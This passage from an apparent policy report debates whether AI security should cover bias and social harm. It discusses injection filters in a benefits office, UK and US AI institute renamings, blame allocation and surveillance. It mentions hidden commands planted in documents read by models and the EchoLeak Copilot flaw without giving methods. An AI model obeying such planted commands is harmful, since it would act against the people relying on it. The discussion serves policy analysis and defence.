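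A biased system that nobody attacked is easier to classify, because under the definitions it is purely a safety problem. Kroll and colleagues cite an American model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used past healthcare costs to estimate how ill people were. Black patients had lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not realise that their choice of measure would cause it. Someone hired to break into the system would have had no reason to look for this bias.

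Other cases fit the definitions less well, including two from earlier in this report.

| Case | Attacker? | Field, by the definitions | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked car injures a pedestrian | Yes | Security for the hijacking, unclear for the injury | The car's security engineers |
| Care model underestimates Black patients' needs | No | Safety | The developers who chose the measure |
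| Injection filter blocks a genuine letter in Turkish | No | Safety | The security team that chose the filter |
| Free résumé template contains hidden text | Unknown | Unknown | Whoever prepares files for the model |

Lin and colleagues recognise the kind of problem that the Turkish letter represents. They note that training a model heavily to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary input, and they count that as a safety concern. A security team can therefore cause a harm that somebody else is officially responsible for preventing. In the case of the résumé template, an employer can delete the hidden text without knowing whether the person who hid it meant to deceive, which nobody may ever learn.

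### The case for a wide scope

Those who want AI security to cover social harm say that the purpose of security is to protect people from the harm software failures cause. Tallam, writing as an AI security specialist, argues that technical failures "can quickly cascade into broader societal harms", including stronger biases and lost trust.

Tallam also describes a feedback loop that could make such harm outlast its cause. If an algorithm rates a neighbourhood as a financial risk, investors put less money into it, its prospects worsen, and new data seem to confirm the rating. Tallam attributes the loop to biased historical data, but an attacker who planted false ratings could start the same loop. A security team that fixed the flaw after a week might consider the incident over, even though the false ratings had already affected the data for the next model.

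Supporters also argue that separate teams miss harms that span their areas of work. In the benefits office, for instance, one team could report accurately on injections and another on refusals, yet both could miss that the system, when attacked, fails mostly for Turkish speakers.

Jiang and colleagues use "security" most broadly, with a layer of "ethical security" that includes legal obligations, accountability and socioeconomic effects. They say they are not equating ethics with conventional cybersecurity, but chose the word to stress that failures to protect rights or assign responsibility can undermine the security of institutions. With this caveat, they concede a good deal to critics. If "security" means both resisting attackers and keeping institutions stable, an expert in one may know very little about the other.

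The arguments for the wide view also justify less than its most ambitious supporters want. They give security teams a reason to examine the social harm that attacks and defences cause, but not to take charge of the biased care model, which involved neither. Kroll and colleagues argue that somebody must examine the whole arrangement, because accidents can happen even when every component works to specification. But they call that work safety, and draw on a long tradition of safety engineering. An organisation could therefore accept their whole argument without changing its security team's duties.

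### The case for a narrow scope

People who favour a narrow scope say that security requires an adversary and a testable property. The example of one document in a million suggests that much of a security specialist's skill is useless without an adversary. Lin and colleagues warn that loose terms can dilute research and produce policies that do not fit the risk.

Money is also limited. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the American government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Split equally among the 20 categories of social impact in the AI Security Map, that would be $500,000 each, which would not pay for much testing of frontier models. But even with a narrow remit, security teams usually know of more flaws than they can repair at once, and they need some idea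 of who would get hurt to choose among them.

Another argument is that technical agencies should stay out of disputes about fairness, because experts cannot resolve them by measurement. Suppose an injection filter catches 90% of documents with hidden commands and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, whichever group they come from. In group A, 1% of documents contain a hidden command, and in group B, 4% do. The share of flags that are right is then

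$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.01}\approx48\%$$

for group A and, by the same calculation, 79% for group B. Honest people in both groups face the same risk of a flag, which seems fair. Yet 52% of the flagged documents in group A are honest, compared with 21% in group B, so a caseworker who treats every flag as proof of cheating will be wrong much more often about group A. As long as the groups differ in how often they cheat, the office can equalise these percentages only by giving the filter different error rates for the two groups. Supporters of the narrow view can reasonably say that politicians and courts should make that choice.

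But an agency can publish both sets of figures without choosing between them. A filter's false alarm rate for speakers of a dialect is as testable as an attack's success rate, so testability is no reason to exclude it. Ordinary security ratings also involve judgement. Microsoft scored one flaw in Copilot 9.3, while NIST scored the same flaw 7.5. The narrow view is most convincing if it lets technical agencies measure social harm and leaves others to decide how much is acceptable.

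### Two fields that exchange findings

Lin and colleagues take a middle position, favoring separate definitions and methods but a single framework for managing risk. They compare an AI system to a building, which needs both safe construction and good locks because neither can replace the other. They recommend testing and monitoring for both accidental failures and weaknesses an attacker could use, a joint response to incidents, and teams that include lawyers, ethicists and social scientists.

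The goals of the two fields can also conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that the openness that helps people debug and trust a model may also reveal its weaknesses to attackers. Neither team can decide well how much to publish without knowing what the other would lose.

In a serious exchange at the benefits office, the security team would report how many genuine documents the filter blocks in each language, and the fairness team would repeat its comparison of refusals while testers attack the system. Each team would have to reply to the other's findings by a set date. Otherwise, the security team could receive its colleagues' figures on Turkish letters and leave the filter unchanged. The middle view therefore depends on whether an organisation is willing to enforce the exchange. It makes little difference to a small charity whose only engineer has to do both jobs.

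### New names for two institutes

On 14 February 2025, the British government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, to the AI Security Institute. In a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The department added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

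Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such an organisation, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He added that other parts of the department were already dealing with bias, for example through a "Fairness Innovation Challenge" that supports socio-technical solutions to discrimination. This division of labour is closer to the middle view than the press release suggests. However, the partners Kyle named for the institute work on defence, crime and cyber security, and the letter included no arrangement for exchange with the people working on bias.

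Kyle also drew the line differently from Lin and colleagues. The letter warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people, so Kyle included some dangers that involve no attacker. Severity seems to have mattered more than intent. This makes a fairness attack hard to classify, because it has an adversary, like other security problems, but results in bias.

Critics doubted that so little had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" (UKTN, 2025). In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". But The Independent noted that in 2023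 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had promised work on "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers.

Both accounts could be true if the institute's staff had spent little time on bias even when it was part of their remit. Even so, explicitly excluding bias discourages staff from starting such work and gives the institute a reason to turn down outsiders who ask for it.

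Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using AI in defence, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" carried out "under the banner of security". Khlaaf wanted independent evaluations, insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced the institute's new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release. Someone who agrees with Khlaaf could accept a narrow remit for the institute and still doubt that it would examine security thoroughly.

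The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security". He said the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and be the industry's main point of contact in government. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to keep AI systems up to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators.

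The US Department of Commerce also asked the centre to assess "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems. Foreign influence works mainly by changing what people believe, so the department still covered social harm when a foreign adversary was behind it.

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's main passage on diversity is about who takes part in managing risk, so NIST could delete it and keep the separate item on evaluating fairness and bias.

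The administration also told the centre to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. This is also a test for bias, and a justifiable one, but somebody has to decide what a balanced answer looks like. The plan therefore kept contested values in a technical agency's work, while dropping some that the administration rejected and adding one it cared about.

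### The position in late 2026

The British institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office from the department where Kyle had put other teams in charge of bias. The AI Security Institute describes its official mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That could include bias, but the government's recent announcements have concerned other dangers. The measures announced in October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) deal with cyber defence, loss of control over AI systems and serious incidents involving AI agents.

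On the same day, the minister for AI said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the government's responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms". The minister's examples were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned social media ban for under-16s. Ministers thus deal with some social harms through legislation, while the institute provides technical expertise. This arrangement works for harms that are easy to recognise and forbid, but is less suited to those that somebody must first discover by testing, such as a filter that blocks too many Turkish letters.

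Despite its name, the AI Security Institute goes well beyond security in the narrow sense of stopping attackers. In November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham read the passage aloud to a parliamentary committee, according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by Byrne (2026), the MP who had asked about AI. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Lin and colleagues would class both as safety concerns. The institute also features research on how chatbots persuade people, which is a social effect whether or not anyone abuses it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate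 path as calls for regulation grew.

American policy has stayed closer to national security. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order letting the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported. That month, a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In September, the White House presented an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

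By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

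This counts against the argument that a narrow remit keeps politics out of technical work. An agency that tests only for cyber-attacks and weapons can still come under pressure to soften its results. Rules about who appoints its director and who decides what to publish would probably protect it better than a narrow remit.

### Who gets the blame

Some critics object to the socio-technical view itself, however broadly security is defined. If people and organisations contribute to every failure, a vendor can blame the customer who connected the model to too many tools, or the user who ignored a notice that AI makes mistakes. Kroll and colleagues make a related complaint about AI safety in general, arguing that many current approaches end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers and to the people who use AI tools.

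The history of car safety, which they also discuss, shows that looking beyond a technology for the causes of harm can either excuse its makers or hold them responsible. The American car industry once supported the view that crashes were isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers, and a matter for traffic police and road designers. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that responsibility was spread across society and included the manufacturers.

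One reply to the objection is to identify who could have prevented each step of a failure, and at what cost. Suppose a vendor could mark outside text more clearly for €1 million, while each of its 500 customers would have to spend €20,000 to get the same protection. The customers would spend €10 million in total, so the vendor should do it. But the vendor cannot know when a manager has changed jobs and should lose the right to waive job requirements, so the employer should keep permissions up to date. The rejected applicant had no control over either safeguard and so deserves none of the blame.

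An organisation should decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, because afterwards everyone has a reason to blame someone else. Kroll and colleagues likewise want organisations to make responsibilities traceable, and they recommend assuming that operators generally act in good faith on the information they have. This does not fully answer the objection, because a large vendor can write a contract that leaves a small customer liable for flaws the customer cannot repair. Mapping responsibilities will not change that contract, so regulators or courts would have to intervene.

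### Surveillance and secrecy

Calling a social problem a security problem can also change what people are willing to do about it, which scholars of international relations call "securitisation". Once officials describe something as a threat, they can more easily justify secrecy and intrusive measures that the public would otherwise question. Lutnick's complaint about censorship under the guise of national security is one version of this worry, a fear of too much control over companies. Khlaaf also suspected that the security label could be a pretext, but warned that it could make officials too lenient with AI systems.

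Surveillance is the more obvious danger in a benefits office. To catch claimants who hide commands in documents, the office could keep every file indefinitely, search each claimant's older documents and pass suspicious cases to the police. Nearly all of the people affected would be innocent, and many could not afford to withdraw their claims. Even measures meant to prevent discrimination can intrude on privacy, since comparing error rates by ethnicity requires the office to record or estimate people's ethnicity.

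A supporter of the wide view can reply that protecting people includes protecting them from the security team. The office could delete hidden text without investigating who put it there, keep documents only as long as an appeal might need them, and store data on ethnicity where caseworkers cannot see it. Parkin and Chua's advice to list legitimate activities as assets would also help, because the same assessment would then cover both the harms and the benefits of the surveillance. These measures work only if somebody outside the security team can enforce them.

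Secrecy about a flaw is sometimes justified before it is repaired, but usually not afterwards. If Microsoft had published every detail of EchoLeak before fixing it, criminals could have used the flaw. When a flaw causes social harm, secrecy also hurts the victims, who often have no other way to find out what happened. A company may notice that its files were stolen, but a claimant whose letter was filtered out needs to be told in time to appeal.

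Outsiders can lose access to such information, as happened when the American centre stopped publishing, though the Associated Press did not establish that security was the reason. The British institute still publishes research on cyber capabilities and persuasion, so a body with "security" in its name can be fairly open. The benefits office could likewise keep the filter's exact rules confidential but publish its error rates for each language and notify every claimant whose document it blocks.
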